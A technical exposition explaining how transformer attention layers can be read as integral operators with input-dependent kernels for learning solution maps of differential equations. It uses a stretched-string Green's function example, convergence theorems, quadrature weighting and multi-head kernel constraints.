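# Transformers as learners of nonlocal operators

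## Background on operators, kernels and attention

A transformer is a neural network that updates a list of items by replacing each one with a weighted combination of all of them. Today's large language models are transformers, but researchers also train transformers on data from functions, such as the temperature along a rod, the velocity of a fluid or the permeability of rock. The task there is to learn an operator, which takes a whole function as input and returns another function. The training data are pairs of functions, rather than the pairs of numbers used in ordinary supervised learning.

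The usual reason to learn an operator is speed. In *Neural Operator* (2022), Kovachki, Li and colleagues trained a network to imitate a numerical solver for two-dimensional fluid flow. The network took 0.005 seconds per prediction, compared with 2.2 seconds for the solver.

### A running example

One small equation is enough to introduce most of the ideas:

$$-u''(x) = f(x), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1, \qquad u(0)=u(1)=0.$$

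Picture a string stretched between two pegs. The function f is the load along the string and u is how far the string sags. Every load produces exactly one sag, so the equation defines an operator from f to u. For this equation the operator has an explicit form:

$$u(x) = \int_0^1 G(x,y)\,f(y)\,dy, \qquad G(x,y)=\min(x,y)\,\bigl(1-\max(x,y)\bigr).$$

The function G is the Green's function of the problem, the weighting that solves a linear differential equation for any right-hand side. If a single unit weight hangs at the point y, the load is zero everywhere else, so u'' = 0 and the string is straight on both sides of the weight. It follows ax on the left and b(1 − x) on the right. The two pieces meet at y, so ay = b(1 − y), and the unit weight makes the slope drop by one there, so a + b = 1. Hence a = 1 − y and b = y, which gives G(x, y) = (1 − y)x for x ≤ y and y(1 − x) for x ≥ y. Any load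 is a sum of many small weights, and the equation is linear, so the total sag is the integral of G against the load.

Raket (2021), in *Differential equations, splines and Gaussian processes*, derives the same function by integrating twice and using the two end conditions to fix the two free constants. Without end conditions, you can add any straight line to u and still satisfy the equation, so no inverse exists. If the string is pinned only on the left and must be level on the right, the Green's function becomes min(x,y), although the differential equation is the same.

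As a check, for the constant load f = 1 the integral gives u(x) = x(1 − x)/2, a parabola with a maximum of 1/8 at x = 1/2.

### Local and nonlocal operators

Differentiation is also an operator, but a local one, because f'(x) depends only on f in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of x. Squaring a function at every point is even more local, since the output at x depends only on f(x).

The string behaves differently, because a weight at 0.9 moves the string at 0.1, by G(0.1, 0.9) = 0.01 per unit of weight. An operator is nonlocal when its output at a point depends on input values away from that point, and here the sag anywhere depends on the load everywhere. The equation is local, since it contains only a second derivative, but its solution map is nonlocal. Kovachki and colleagues point out that this is normal for differential equations, and it is why a network that uses only input from a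 small neighbourhood of each point does badly at solving them. *Operator Learning* (2025) explains that a wide class of linear boundary value problems also have solution maps in this integral form, as does the heat equation on an unbounded domain, with a Gaussian in place of G.

In some models the governing equation is nonlocal from the start. Nonlocal diffusion replaces the second derivative of ordinary diffusion with an integral,

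$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}(x,t) = \int J(x-y)\,\bigl(u(y,t)-u(x,t)\bigr)\,dy,$$

where J(x − y) is the rate at which material jumps between x and y. Ordinary diffusion describes particles that creep to neighbouring points, while this equation describes particles that hop.

Both examples so far are linear, so twice the load gives twice the sag, but many operators of practical interest are nonlinear. Darcy's equation for flow through porous rock, −∇·(a∇u) = f, has a permeability a that varies from place to place, and the operator of interest often maps a to the pressure u with the source f held constant. Doubling a halves u, so no fixed weighting of a can reproduce the map. For each a, however, u depends linearly on f through a kernel, the Green's function for that a. Attention looks most promising in this case, where the kernel changes with the input.

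### Three meanings of "kernel"

The word "kernel" does three jobs in this literature, and papers often switch between them without notice.

An **integral kernel** is the function K(x,y) that weights the input at y when an integral operator computes its output at x. The Green's function G is an integral kernel, and it need not be symmetric. For example, the solution of u' = f with u(0) = 0 is the integral of f from 0 to x, so the kernel equals 1 when y ≤ x and 0 otherwise. Raket states that Green's functions are symmetric in general, but the one in his own first-derivative example is not.

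A **reproducing kernel** measures the similarity between two inputs. It must be symmetric and positive-definite (roughly, it behaves like an inner product), and it defines a space of candidate functions to fit to data. The predicted value at a new point is a weighted sum of its similarities to the observed points, with weights found by solving a linear system. When the inputs are themselves functions, the same method fits operators.

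Integral kernels and reproducing kernels are easy to confuse because one formula can serve as both. Raket shows that the string problem's Green's function, G(x,y) = min(x,y) − xy, is also the covariance of the Brownian bridge, a random path pinned to zero at both ends, and uses it as the similarity function for smoothing noisy measurements of a curve. Integrating a load against G gives the string's sag, while in the smoothing problem G specifies how strongly two values of the same curve should agree. *A Kernel-based Stochastic Approximation Framework for Nonlinear Operator Learning* (2025) uses both kinds of kernel. The unknown is a Green's function, which is an integral kernel, and a separate reproducing kernel, which compares one pair of points (x,y) with another, defines the space in which to look for it.

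An **attention kernel** is the integral kernel that an attention layer computes from each input and then applies. The construction in *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) shows two differences from the other senses of "kernel". The attention scores used to compute the kernel may be asymmetric, so it is generally not a reproducing kernel. The kernel also depends on the entire input function, so the operator is nonlinear even though it looks like a weighted integral.

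### Sampling a function

A computer stores f only as its values at a finite set of points, called the discretisation. The integral then becomes a sum in which each sample is multiplied by a quadrature weight, the share of the domain that its point represents.

The string example shows why the weights are needed. For f = 1, the true sag at the middle is 0.125. A plain average of G(0.5, y) over five evenly spaced samples, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, gives 0.13. Replacing the middle sample with five points spread over the middle fifth of the string makes the estimate worse. The plain average rises to 0.17 because that fifth now counts five times as much as each of the others. Weighting each point by the width of its cell (0.2 for the outer four, 0.04 for the inner five) gives 0.1252.

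*Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning* (Berner, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point for neural networks in general. A layer that averages over samples without weights has no unique limit as the grid gets finer, because the result depends on where the extra points fall.

A learned map should not depend on the grid because the grid is not part of the problem. The string sags the same way however many sensors someone attaches to it. Grid independence is also useful in practice, because simulation data often come on irregular meshes of different sizes, and high-resolution runs take so much computation that it is preferable to train mostly on coarse data and predict on fine grids. Kovachki and colleagues' definition requires a model with a fixed number of parameters to accept samples at any set of points, give an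 output at any point, and converge to a single operator as the samples fill the domain. Convergence is the most demanding condition, since many networks accept a finer grid but compute something different on it.

Ordinary convolutional networks are the standard example of a model that depends on grid resolution. Their filters span a fixed number of grid points, so on a finer grid each filter covers a smaller piece of the domain, and in the limit the layer becomes purely local. Kovachki and colleagues measured this effect on Darcy flow, training and testing each model at the same resolution. A fully convolutional network had a relative error of 2.5% on an 85 × 85 grid and 11% on a 421 × 421 grid. A Fourier neural operator, described below, stayed at about 1% on both.

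### The neural operator layer

A neural operator is a network whose layers are themselves operators, so that the same parameters serve any sampling of the input. Kovachki and colleagues build it from a layer that turns a function v into a new function:

$$v_{\text{new}}(x)=\sigma\!\left(W\,v(x)+\int_D \kappa(x,y)\,v(y)\,dy+b(x)\right).$$

Here v(x) is a vector of numbers at each point x of the domain D. The matrix W multiplies this vector at each point separately, while the kernel κ moves information across the domain. The kernel is usually a small neural network that takes two positions and returns a matrix. The term b is an offset, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without σ, a stack of layers would reduce to a single linear operator plus an offset, which could not represent the nonlinear Darcy map from a to u. A pointwise network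 before the first layer increases the number of channels, and another after the last layer reduces it to the number in the output.

Without W, b and σ, a single layer reduces to the string formula with κ in place of G. With J sample points, computing the integral requires J² kernel values, one for every pair of points, and most variants of the design were developed to avoid this.

The Fourier neural operator restricts κ to a function of x − y and stores it as a limited number of Fourier coefficients, which reduces the computation to about J log J operations on a regular grid. In its basic form, DeepONet uses two networks instead of such layers. A "branch" network maps the input's values at fixed sensor points to a list of coefficients, and a "trunk" network maps an output position to the values of equally many basis functions. The prediction is the sum of their products.

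### The attention formula

A transformer operates on a list of vectors called tokens. In a language model, a token represents a piece of text. In operator learning, it can represent one sample of a function, consisting of the position x_i and the value f(x_i).

From each token v_i the layer computes three further vectors by multiplying with three learned matrices: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value w_i. The query of token i and the key of token j together determine how much j contributes to i, and the value is what j contributes. In the standard form, which Berner and colleagues also use,

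$$\text{out}_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\,w_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{m}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{m}\right)}.$$

Dividing the score q_i · k_j by √m, where m is the length of the query vectors, keeps scores from growing with m. The rest of the formula for α is the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights for each query are positive and sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

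A full transformer block runs several copies of the attention formula in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs with another learned matrix. It then adds the original token v_i to the result, which is called a residual connection. Finally, a small feed-forward network processes each token separately, with the same parameters for all of them and usually a second residual connection around it. Most versions also rescale the vectors between these steps to keep training stable.

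The residual connection in a transformer layer corresponds to W v(x) in a neural operator layer, the feed-forward network to the nonlinearity, and the sum over tokens to the integral, with α in place of κ. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) classifies integral layers by whether their kernel depends on positions alone, on positions and the network's original input, or on positions and the current hidden function v. Attention belongs to the last class. *Zero-shot generalization of transformer neural operators to larger domains* (2026) treats the usual sum over tokens as a random-sampling estimate of an integral over the domain. This interpretation needs a proof and some conditions on the sampling.

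In this formula, the weights depend only on the tokens, so positions affect the output only if the tokens encode them or the scores include an extra position term. If a transformer without position information receives the load f = 1, all its tokens are identical, so all its outputs are identical too, but the correct solution is a parabola.

### Predicting the output and recovering the kernel

Suppose someone has many pairs of loads and sags but does not know the equation. Two different goals are available. The forward problem is to predict the sag for a new load. The inverse problem is to recover G itself. (Kovachki and colleagues use "inverse problem" in another common sense, reconstructing the initial state of a flow from later measurements.)

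Recovering the kernel (the inverse problem) also solves the forward problem of predicting the output. If a learned kernel is within a small distance of G at every pair (x,y), then its predictions are close to the true sags for every load up to a given size, including loads unlike any in the training data. But accurate predictions on the training loads do not guarantee an accurate kernel. If every training load is constant along the string, the kernel K(x,y) = x(1 − x)/2, which does not depend on y, fits every example exactly. Yet it predicts a flat string for the load sin(2πx), whose true sag is sin(2πx)/(4π²). The data determine the operator on constant loads but leave the kernel almost entirely undetermined. A kernel is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, which depends as much on how varied the inputs are as on how many there are.

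With varied inputs, both problems can be solved well. Kovachki and colleagues trained a single kernel layer on the string equation with 1,000 pairs of functions on an 85-point grid, drawing the loads from a random distribution of continuous functions. The relative test error was 10⁻⁷, and a plot of the learned kernel looks nearly the same as G. The plot is weaker evidence than the test error because it doesn't measure the distance between the two kernels. *An Optimal Weighted Least-Squares Method for Operator Learning* (2025) measures two errors for the same equation, one for the operator's outputs and one for the kernel as a function of two variables, and finds that the learned kernel converges to G as the fitted model grows.

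Those models had the right form built in, with one fixed kernel and nothing else. A transformer has a kernel that changes with the input, several heads, and a nonlinear network after every layer. Claiming that it learns nonlocal operators in the same sense therefore requires answering three questions. The first is whether an attention layer is an integral operator with a learned kernel, whatever the sampling. The second is which kernels it can produce, and which operators a stack of such layers can approximate. The third is whether training on a finite set of examples can recover the kernel or only produce accurate outputs.

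## Deriving attention as an integral over a domain

The weighted sum in an attention layer looks like the sum that approximates an integral, and a few lines of algebra make the connection exact. Let the tokens be samples of a function v on a domain D, so that token j is v(x_j). Write q(x) = W_Q v(x), k(x) = W_K v(x) and w(x) = W_V v(x) for the query, key and value at the point x, where W_Q, W_K and W_V are the three learned matrices. The attention formula becomes

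$$\text{out}_i=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(q(x_i)\cdot k(x_j)/\sqrt m\right)w(x_j)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(q(x_i)\cdot k(x_l)/\sqrt m\right)}.$$

### From the sum to the integral

Suppose the n points are independent random draws, uniform over D. An average over such points estimates an integral,

$$\frac{|D|}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g(x_j)\approx\int_D g(y)\,dy,$$

where |D| is the length, area or volume of D. This is Monte Carlo integration, and its typical error shrinks like 1/√n. For g(y) = y on the interval from 0 to 1, where the integral is 0.5, the typical error is 0.029 with 100 points and 0.0029 with 10,000.

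Attention has one sum above the fraction line and one below it. Multiplying both by |D|/n leaves the fraction unchanged and turns each sum into an estimate of an integral. With the integrals in place of their estimates, the layer is

$$\mathcal A(v)(x)=\int_D \kappa_v(x,y)\,w(y)\,dy,\qquad \kappa_v(x,y)=\frac{\exp\!\left(q(x)\cdot k(y)/\sqrt m\right)}{\int_D \exp\!\left(q(x)\cdot k(s)/\sqrt m\right)ds}.$$

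This is continuum attention, and κ_v is its attention kernel. The softmax denominator has become a second integral, so the integral of the kernel over y equals one for every x. The factors |D|/n cancel, so standard code doesn't need the number of points or the size of the domain.

Kovachki and colleagues argue in the other direction, with a proposition that attention is a special case of a neural operator layer. They set W in that layer to the identity and the offset b to zero, and choose a kernel of the form above, multiplied by a learned matrix. Estimating both integrals by Monte Carlo then gives a transformer block with one head. Multiple heads correspond to a sum of such kernels.

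Their general framework allows kernels that depend on x, y, v(x) and v(y), but the softmax denominator involves v everywhere, so they first have to extend the framework to kernels that depend on the whole function. The printed formula also normalises over the wrong variable. Its denominator integrates over the queries for a fixed key, so the weights from each input point add up to one across all the outputs, whereas in ordinary softmax the weights for each output add up to one across all the inputs. Integrating over the keys for a fixed query corrects the formula, and the proof still holds because Monte Carlo works equally well for either integral.

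*Continuum Attention for Neural Operators* (Calvello, Kovachki and colleagues, 2024) derives the same operator using probability, and normalises over the correct variable, y. For each x, the normalised exponentiated scores define a probability density over D, and the output at x is the expected value of w(y) when y follows that density. The paper first gives this definition for a finite set of positions 1, …, N, where the expectation is exactly the standard attention formula.

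The finite version of attention describes text better than the integral does. Kovachki and colleagues treat a sentence as a word-valued function on the interval from 0 to 1, so that adding words refines the grid. The analogy is loose, because an extra word usually changes the sentence, whereas an extra sensor on a string doesn't change the load.

### The kernel changes with the input

The layer is nonlinear, unlike the solution operator of the string problem, because v determines both the kernel κ_v and the values that the kernel weights.

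For the input v(y) = y on the interval from 0 to 1, with one channel and all three matrices equal to 1, the output at x = 1 is the integral of y·e^y divided by the integral of e^y, which is 0.582. If the input doubles to v(y) = 2y, a fixed kernel would give 1.164, but attention gives 1.537. This is because the query and the key both double, which quadruples every score and shifts the kernel's weight towards the points where v is large.

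The Green's function of Darcy's equation also changes with the input, but the differential equation determines how, whereas attention uses one particular form of dependence, a softmax of dot products.

### The convergence theorem

Replacing sums with integrals is only legitimate if the sums converge. Calvello and colleagues prove that they do, under the following assumptions. The domain D is bounded, the matrices are fixed, and the inputs come from a compact set B of continuous functions on D including its boundary. (Roughly, a set is compact if a finite list of its members comes within any chosen distance of all the others.) The sample points y_1, …, y_n are independent and uniform over D. If 𝒜_n(v) denotes ordinary attention computed from those n samples, with the query at an arbitrary point x, then

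$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\;\sup_{v\in B}\;\mathbb E\,\max_{x}\bigl|\mathcal A(v)(x)-\mathcal A_n(v)(x)\bigr|=0.$$

The expectation is over the random sample points. The maximum over x means the approximation is good everywhere in the domain, and the supremum over v means the same n works for every input in B.

The proof has three steps. First, for a single function v, the variance of a Monte Carlo average falls like 1/n, so the error averaged over the domain falls like 1/√n. This requires the denominator to stay away from zero, which it does because a bounded v gives bounded scores. Second, the outputs 𝒜_n(v) are all averages of the same continuous functions, so they cannot oscillate more and more wildly as n grows. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, the error then vanishes at every x, not just on average. Third, because B is compact, some finite list of functions comes close to every function in B,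 and checking that list is enough to extend the result to all of B.

Only the first step has a convergence rate, and its constant is large. If the scores lie between −S and S, the bound contains a factor of at least e^{4S}, which is about 55 for S = 1 and about 485 million for S = 5. Real errors should be far smaller than this worst case, but it makes sense that they would grow with S. When the scores vary a lot, the kernel concentrates on a small part of the domain, where few of the samples fall. The full theorem gives no rate, so it can't be used to determine how fine a grid must be.

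The continuity assumption also excludes some common data. In one standard version of the Darcy problem, which both papers use in experiments, the permeability jumps between 3 and 12. Calvello and colleagues show that continuum attention maps bounded functions to bounded functions, so it is still well defined for such an input, but their convergence theorem doesn't apply. The variance argument in the first step requires little more than boundedness, so convergence on average over the domain should still hold.

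### Irregular samples

Uniform random points are convenient for a proof, but simulation data usually come on a grid or a mesh. Calvello and colleagues remark that a similar result holds for a uniform grid. On an irregular mesh, the plain formula has the same kind of error as the plain average in the string example. The softmax forces the weights to sum to one, but that doesn't prevent the error.

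Let v(y) = y on [0, 1], sampled at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, and let all the scores be equal. Attention should then return the average of v over the interval, which is 0.5. The softmax gives each sample a weight of 0.2, so the output is (0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 1)/5 = 0.32. This is too low because four of the five points lie in the left third of the interval.

The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring samples with straight lines and takes the area underneath, so each point's quadrature weight is half the total length of the gaps next to it. The weights here are 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.35. They also sum to one, but the output is now 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.35 = 0.5, the true value.

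For general scores the quadrature weights Δ_j have to appear in both sums, as in the version that Berner and colleagues give:

$$\text{out}_i=\frac{\sum_{j}\exp\!\left(q(x_i)\cdot k(x_j)/\sqrt m\right)w(x_j)\,\Delta_j}{\sum_{l}\exp\!\left(q(x_i)\cdot k(x_l)/\sqrt m\right)\Delta_l}.$$

If all the Δ_j are equal they cancel, and the formula reduces to standard attention. This is why plain attention works on regular grids.

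Quadrature weights remove the bias towards crowded regions but not the ordinary error of a coarse grid. With the same five points and the scores of the earlier example (v(y) = y, all matrices 1, output at x = 1), the true value is 0.582. Plain attention gives 0.470 and the weighted version gives 0.648. The weighted version is closer, but it still approximates the integrands by straight lines between 0.3 and 1. More points would remove that error, but they would remove the error of plain attention only if they also evened out the spacing.

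On the sphere, for example, even a regular grid with equal steps in latitude and longitude is uneven, because its points crowd around the poles. The function sin²(latitude) is 0 at the equator and 1 at the poles. Its average over the surface of the sphere is 1/3, but its average over the grid points tends to 1/2 as the grid is refined. With equal scores, plain attention would therefore converge to 1/2 instead of 1/3.

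Bonev, Rietmann and colleagues (2025), in *Attention on the Sphere*, avoid this by first writing attention as an integral over the sphere and then choosing quadrature weights for the grid. The integral commutes with rotations (rotating the input rotates the output in the same way), and the weighted sum does so approximately. They also define a local version, whose kernel is zero beyond a fixed distance along the surface. Unlike the filters of a convolutional network, this neighbourhood keeps its size as the grid gets finer.

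The weights are easy to add to existing softmax code, because multiplying an exponential by Δ_j is the same as adding log Δ_j to the score. Bonev and colleagues pass them in through the attention mask, an input that ordinary transformer libraries already provide. Computing the weights is harder in general. The trapezoid rule is enough on a line, and Berner and colleagues use a triangulation to derive the weights for scattered points in the plane. Calvello and colleagues' general formula multiplies the differences between the coordinates of successive points. This is correct on a line, but on a two-dimensional grid it gives zero for neighbours in the same row, because they share a coordinate.

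These examples explain an apparent contradiction. Kovachki and colleagues list transformers among the models that accept any resolution but "fail to converge to a continuum operator". Later in the same paper they derive a transformer block from an integral operator, and Calvello and colleagues prove convergence. These claims rely on different meanings of "refining the grid". Kovachki and colleagues allow any growing sequence of point sets that eventually comes close to every point of the domain, even if the points concentrate in some parts of it. The theorem of Calvello and colleagues assumes uniform sampling.

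The claim that transformers converge to a continuum operator is correct for uniform sampling or weighted attention, and the claim that they don't is correct for plain attention on arbitrary meshes. If the samples follow some density ρ over the domain, plain attention converges to continuum attention with an extra factor ρ(y) in both the numerator and the normalizing integral, so the limiting operator depends on how the function is sampled. If the refinement alternates between concentrating samples on one side of the domain and on the other, there may be no limit. When each sample is weighted by the size of its cell, the sums converge to the same integrals under every refinement, provided the input is continuous.

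### Attention without the softmax

The softmax is not needed for the integral. Cao (2021), in *Choose a Transformer*, drops it and divides by the number of points instead. Let Q, K and V be the matrices with n rows and d columns whose rows are the queries, keys and values at the n grid points. Cao defines two layers:

$$\text{Fourier type: } Z=\frac{(QK^{\top})V}{n},\qquad \text{Galerkin type: } Z=\frac{Q\,(K^{\top}V)}{n}.$$

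Fourier-type attention first normalises Q and K, and Galerkin-type attention first normalises K and V. The factor 1/n is the quadrature weight of a uniform grid on a domain of size one. Equal weights cancel in softmax attention, but in these two types they don't, so without 1/n the output would double whenever the number of points doubled. On an irregular grid, each point's weight Δ_j must replace 1/n inside the sum.

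The Fourier type goes with the usual reading of the matrices, in which each row belongs to one point. Row i of the output is

$$z(x_i)=\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^{n}\bigl(q(x_i)\cdot k(x_l)\bigr)\,w(x_l)\approx\int_D \bigl(q(x_i)\cdot k(y)\bigr)\,w(y)\,dy,$$

which is an integral operator with the kernel q(x)·k(y). Unlike a softmax kernel, it can be negative and need not integrate to one.

The Galerkin type goes with a reading by columns. Column l of Q contains one number for every grid point, so it is a sampled function q_l, and the same holds for K and V. Column j of the output is then

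$$z_j(x)\approx\sum_{l=1}^{d}\left(\int_D k_l(y)\,w_j(y)\,dy\right)q_l(x).$$

Cao's Galerkin-type attention layer computes how much each value function overlaps with each key function and uses the overlaps as coefficients for combining the query functions. The name comes from Galerkin methods, which solve differential equations by writing the unknown as a combination of chosen functions and finding the coefficients by integrating the equation against test functions. In attention, the model learns both sets of functions.

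The string problem fits this form. Its Green's function is the sum of 2 sin(lπx) sin(lπy)/(lπ)² over all positive integers l. If the key functions are k_l(y) = √2 sin(lπy), the query functions are q_l(x) = √2 sin(lπx)/(lπ)², and the value is the load f, the Galerkin formula without its normalisation gives the first d terms of the series for the sag. For the constant load f = 1, the first term alone gives a sag of 0.129 at the middle of the string, and the first three give 0.124, compared with the exact value of 0.125.

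Apart from the normalisation, the two types are the same map, because matrix multiplication is associative and (QKᵀ)V = Q(KᵀV). Only the amount of work differs. Forming QKᵀ first takes on the order of n²d multiplications, and forming KᵀV first takes on the order of nd². With 8,192 points and 128 channels, that is about 8.6 billion against 134 million. Cao measured the cost of stacks of attention layers on 8,192 points:

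| Attention | Order of operations | Memory (GB) | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | n²d | 18.53 | 4.12 |
| Fourier type | n²d | 10.80 | 5.46 |
| Softmax on queries and keys separately | nd² | 2.73 | 10.98 |
| Galerkin type | nd² | 2.53 | 19.20 |

The n²d in the Fourier row comes from the order in which Cao multiplies the matrices, not from the formula. In *Transformer for Partial Differential Equations' Operator Learning*, Li, Meidani and Barati Farimani (2022) point out that the order that takes less computation, Q(KᵀV), works for both types. Ordinary softmax attention can't use this order because it applies the exponential to QKᵀ before multiplying by V, so the code has to compute all n² scores.

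The softmax-free layers are also nonlinear. Q, K and V are each linear in the input, so without normalisation, doubling the input multiplies the output by eight. If two of the three are normalised, doubling the input roughly doubles the output. But the kernel still depends on the input, so the output for a sum of two inputs is not the sum of their outputs.

Cao also proves an approximation result for the Galerkin type. For some choice of the matrices, attention followed by a pointwise network approximates a given target function as well as the best combination of the current query functions, up to a constant. The constant doesn't grow with the number of grid points if the test functions are rich enough. Galerkin methods for differential equations need a similar condition. The theorem assumes that the columns are samples of useful basis functions, and it shows that good matrices exist, but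 not that training finds them.

### Output at other points

In every version so far, computing 𝒜(v)(x) requires the query q(x), which depends on v(x). The layer can therefore give an output only at points where the input has been sampled, so it does not meet the definition of a neural operator. This limitation is easy to miss in the integral notation.

Cross-attention removes the limitation by computing the queries from something other than the input function. Li and colleagues compute them from the coordinates of the output points alone, while the keys and values still come from the input samples. The Galerkin formula then gives an output at any y:

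$$z_s(y)=\sum_{l=1}^{d}\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}k_l(x_i)\,w_s(x_i)\right)q_l(y).$$

The term in brackets acts as a DeepONet's branch network and q_l(y) as its trunk network. Li and colleagues note that their layer, without the feed-forward network that follows it, is a special case of a DeepONet, but it doesn't need fixed sensor locations as a basic branch network does. Calvello and colleagues prove the convergence theorem for softmax cross-attention too, where the input and output functions can have different domains.

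### Attention between pieces of a function

If every sample on a 416 × 416 grid is a token, there are 173,056 tokens, and softmax attention computes about 30 billion scores per head. Image models avoid this by dividing the picture into patches and making each patch a token. Calvello and colleagues apply the same idea to functions.

They divide D into P pieces of the same shape, so that a function on D becomes a list of P functions v_1, …, v_P on one small domain D′. The score between pieces i and j is an integral over D′,

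$$s_{ij}=\int_{D'} (W_Q v_i)(x)\cdot(W_K v_j)(x)\,dx,$$

and the new piece i is a softmax-weighted sum of the functions W_V v_1, …, W_V v_P. With 64 square patches there are 4,096 scores, each a sum over 2,704 grid points. That makes about 11 million products per channel instead of 30 billion.

The continuum limit is different here because the sum over pieces stays finite however fine the grid becomes. The sum therefore needs no Monte Carlo argument, and refining the grid only makes the integrals inside the scores more accurate.

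The standard vision transformer lacks this property because it flattens each patch into a vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix. A patch of 52 × 52 samples gives 2,704 numbers per channel. At twice the resolution it gives 10,816, and the matrix no longer has the right dimensions. Calvello and colleagues replace the matrix with an integral operator on the patch, which accepts any resolution. In a second design they also make W_Q, W_K and W_V integral operators.

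In the second design, if W_V acts on each point separately, the output at a point combines values only from the matching points in each piece. For a string of length 1 cut into four equal pieces, the output at 0.1 combines the values at 0.1, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.85, with weights that depend on the whole function. No ordinary kernel K(x,y) describes this, because all the weight falls on four isolated points. If W_V is an integral operator, the output combines values from entire pieces.

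Patching also breaks the continuity that attention between points preserves. Take v(y) = y on the string with equal scores and W_V = 1. Just left of the first cut, at 0.249, the output is the average of 0.249, 0.499, 0.749 and 0.999, which is 0.624. Just right of it, at 0.251, the output is the average of 0.001, 0.251, 0.501 and 0.751, which is 0.376. The output jumps at the cut even though the input is continuous there. Calvello and colleagues see such jumps in their error plots and add a convolution after the last layer to smooth them.

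### An identity that holds before training

All these derivations are algebra plus a limit, and none of them involves training. A softmax layer with random matrices is an integral operator with an input-dependent kernel, just as a trained one is. So is a layer in a language model, if a sentence is treated as a function. The identity fixes the form of the map and shows which sums need quadrature weights, but it is not evidence that a trained network's kernel resembles the Green's function of the equation underlying the data.

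Calvello and colleagues prove universal approximation with W_Q and W_K set to zero, which makes every score zero and the attention kernel equal to 1/|D| everywhere. The layer then only averages over the domain. With pointwise networks before and after it, this is still enough to approximate any continuous operator on a compact set of inputs. So for any compact set of continuous loads on the string, a transformer with a constant attention kernel can predict the sag to any desired accuracy, even though that kernel looks nothing like G.

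## Which kernels a single attention layer can produce

A transformer can predict accurately even if its attention kernel doesn't resemble the Green's function. Whether the kernel could resemble it is an algebraic question. The softmax and the length of the key vectors both restrict the kernel, and both restrictions affect the string problem.

### Positive weights that sum to one

Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so a head's output at each point x is a weighted average of the values. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) describes how this confines the output to the convex hull of the value vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all. With a single channel, the hull is the interval between the lowest and highest values.

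A head therefore maps constant values to the same constant. Suppose the value at each point is the load f(y). For f = 1, one head returns 1 at every x, whatever its queries and keys are, and scaling the values with W_V only changes the constant. The true sag is x(1 − x)/2, so one head alone cannot be the solution operator of the string problem.

What fails here is the total weight, since G itself is positive and splits into a total weight and a density:

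$$G(x,y)=\frac{x(1-x)}{2}\,p(x,y),\qquad p(x,y)=\begin{cases}2y/x, & y\le x\\ 2(1-y)/(1-x), & y\ge x.\end{cases}$$

For each x, p is a triangle over the string with area one and a peak of height 2 at y = x. A head with kernel p averages the load, with the most weight near x. The pointwise network after it then multiplies the result by x(1 − x)/2, which it can compute if the token carries the position x. Any positive kernel can be split in the same way.

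A softmax head can approximate p but cannot match it exactly. To match it, the scores would have to equal log p plus a term that depends only on x, and log p goes to minus infinity at the pegs, where p is zero. Finite scores can make the weight at the pegs tiny, but not zero.

These limits apply to the attention weights when the value is the load itself. A pointwise network before the layer can instead put y·f(y), or another combination of position and load, into the value. The block is then far less restricted than its attention kernel.

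### Signed kernels from several heads

The slope of the string is also an integral of the load. Its kernel is the derivative of G with respect to x, which equals −y for y below x and 1 − y for y above x. Load to the right of x raises the slope at x, and load to the left lowers it. A density multiplied by a factor that depends on x has a single sign at each x, so one head fails here even with rescaling. Two heads are enough:

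$$u'(x)=\frac{(1-x)^2}{2}\int_x^1 \frac{2(1-y)}{(1-x)^2}\,f(y)\,dy-\frac{x^2}{2}\int_0^x \frac{2y}{x^2}\,f(y)\,dy.$$

Each integral is now an average with positive weights that sum to one. For f = 1 both averages equal 1, and the formula gives 1/2 − x, the slope of the parabola x(1 − x)/2. In *All Roads Lead to Markov Kernel Networks*, Mis, Teolis and colleagues (2026) do the same for signed kernels in general, splitting each one into its positive and negative parts and assigning these to different heads.

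Adding heads does not remove the problem with constants, however. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Attention to Connection Laplacian*, prove that a layer with several heads is exactly equivalent to a single kernel whose values are matrices,

$$K(x,y)=\sum_{h}\kappa_h(x,y)\,M_h,$$

where M_h is the value matrix of head h multiplied by that head's part of the output matrix. The entries of K can have either sign and can vary from one pair of points to another. But each κ_h integrates to one, so the integral of K over y is the sum of the M_h, which is the same at every x. With the load as the value, any number of heads still turns f = 1 into a constant. The factors (1 − x)²/2 and x²/2 in the slope formula must come from the feed-forward network, which needs the outputs of the two heads in separate channels.

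*ZeroS* (2026) gets both positive and negative weights from one head by subtracting the constant part of the softmax, 1/t for t tokens, so that the weights sum to zero. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 then give weights of about 0.33, −0.09 and −0.24. A constant load now produces zero, which is still not a parabola. Cao's softmax-free layers avoid both constraints.

### Attention minus the identity

The unit sum also has a useful consequence. Because κ_v(x,·) integrates to one, v(x) equals the integral of κ_v(x,y)v(x) over y. If W_V is the identity, subtracting v(x) from the output gives

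$$\mathcal A(v)(x)-v(x)=\int_D \kappa_v(x,y)\,\bigl(v(y)-v(x)\bigr)\,dy.$$

This is the right-hand side of the nonlocal diffusion equation, with κ_v in place of J. One time step of length 1, starting from v, gives exactly 𝒜(v). J depends only on x − y and stays fixed, while κ_v changes with v.

The residual connection does not break the correspondence. If a block adds c times the attention output to v, with c positive, then

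$$v+c\,\mathcal A(v)=(1+c)\left[v+\frac{c}{1+c}\bigl(\mathcal A(v)-v\bigr)\right],$$

which is a diffusion step of length c/(1 + c) followed by a rescaling.

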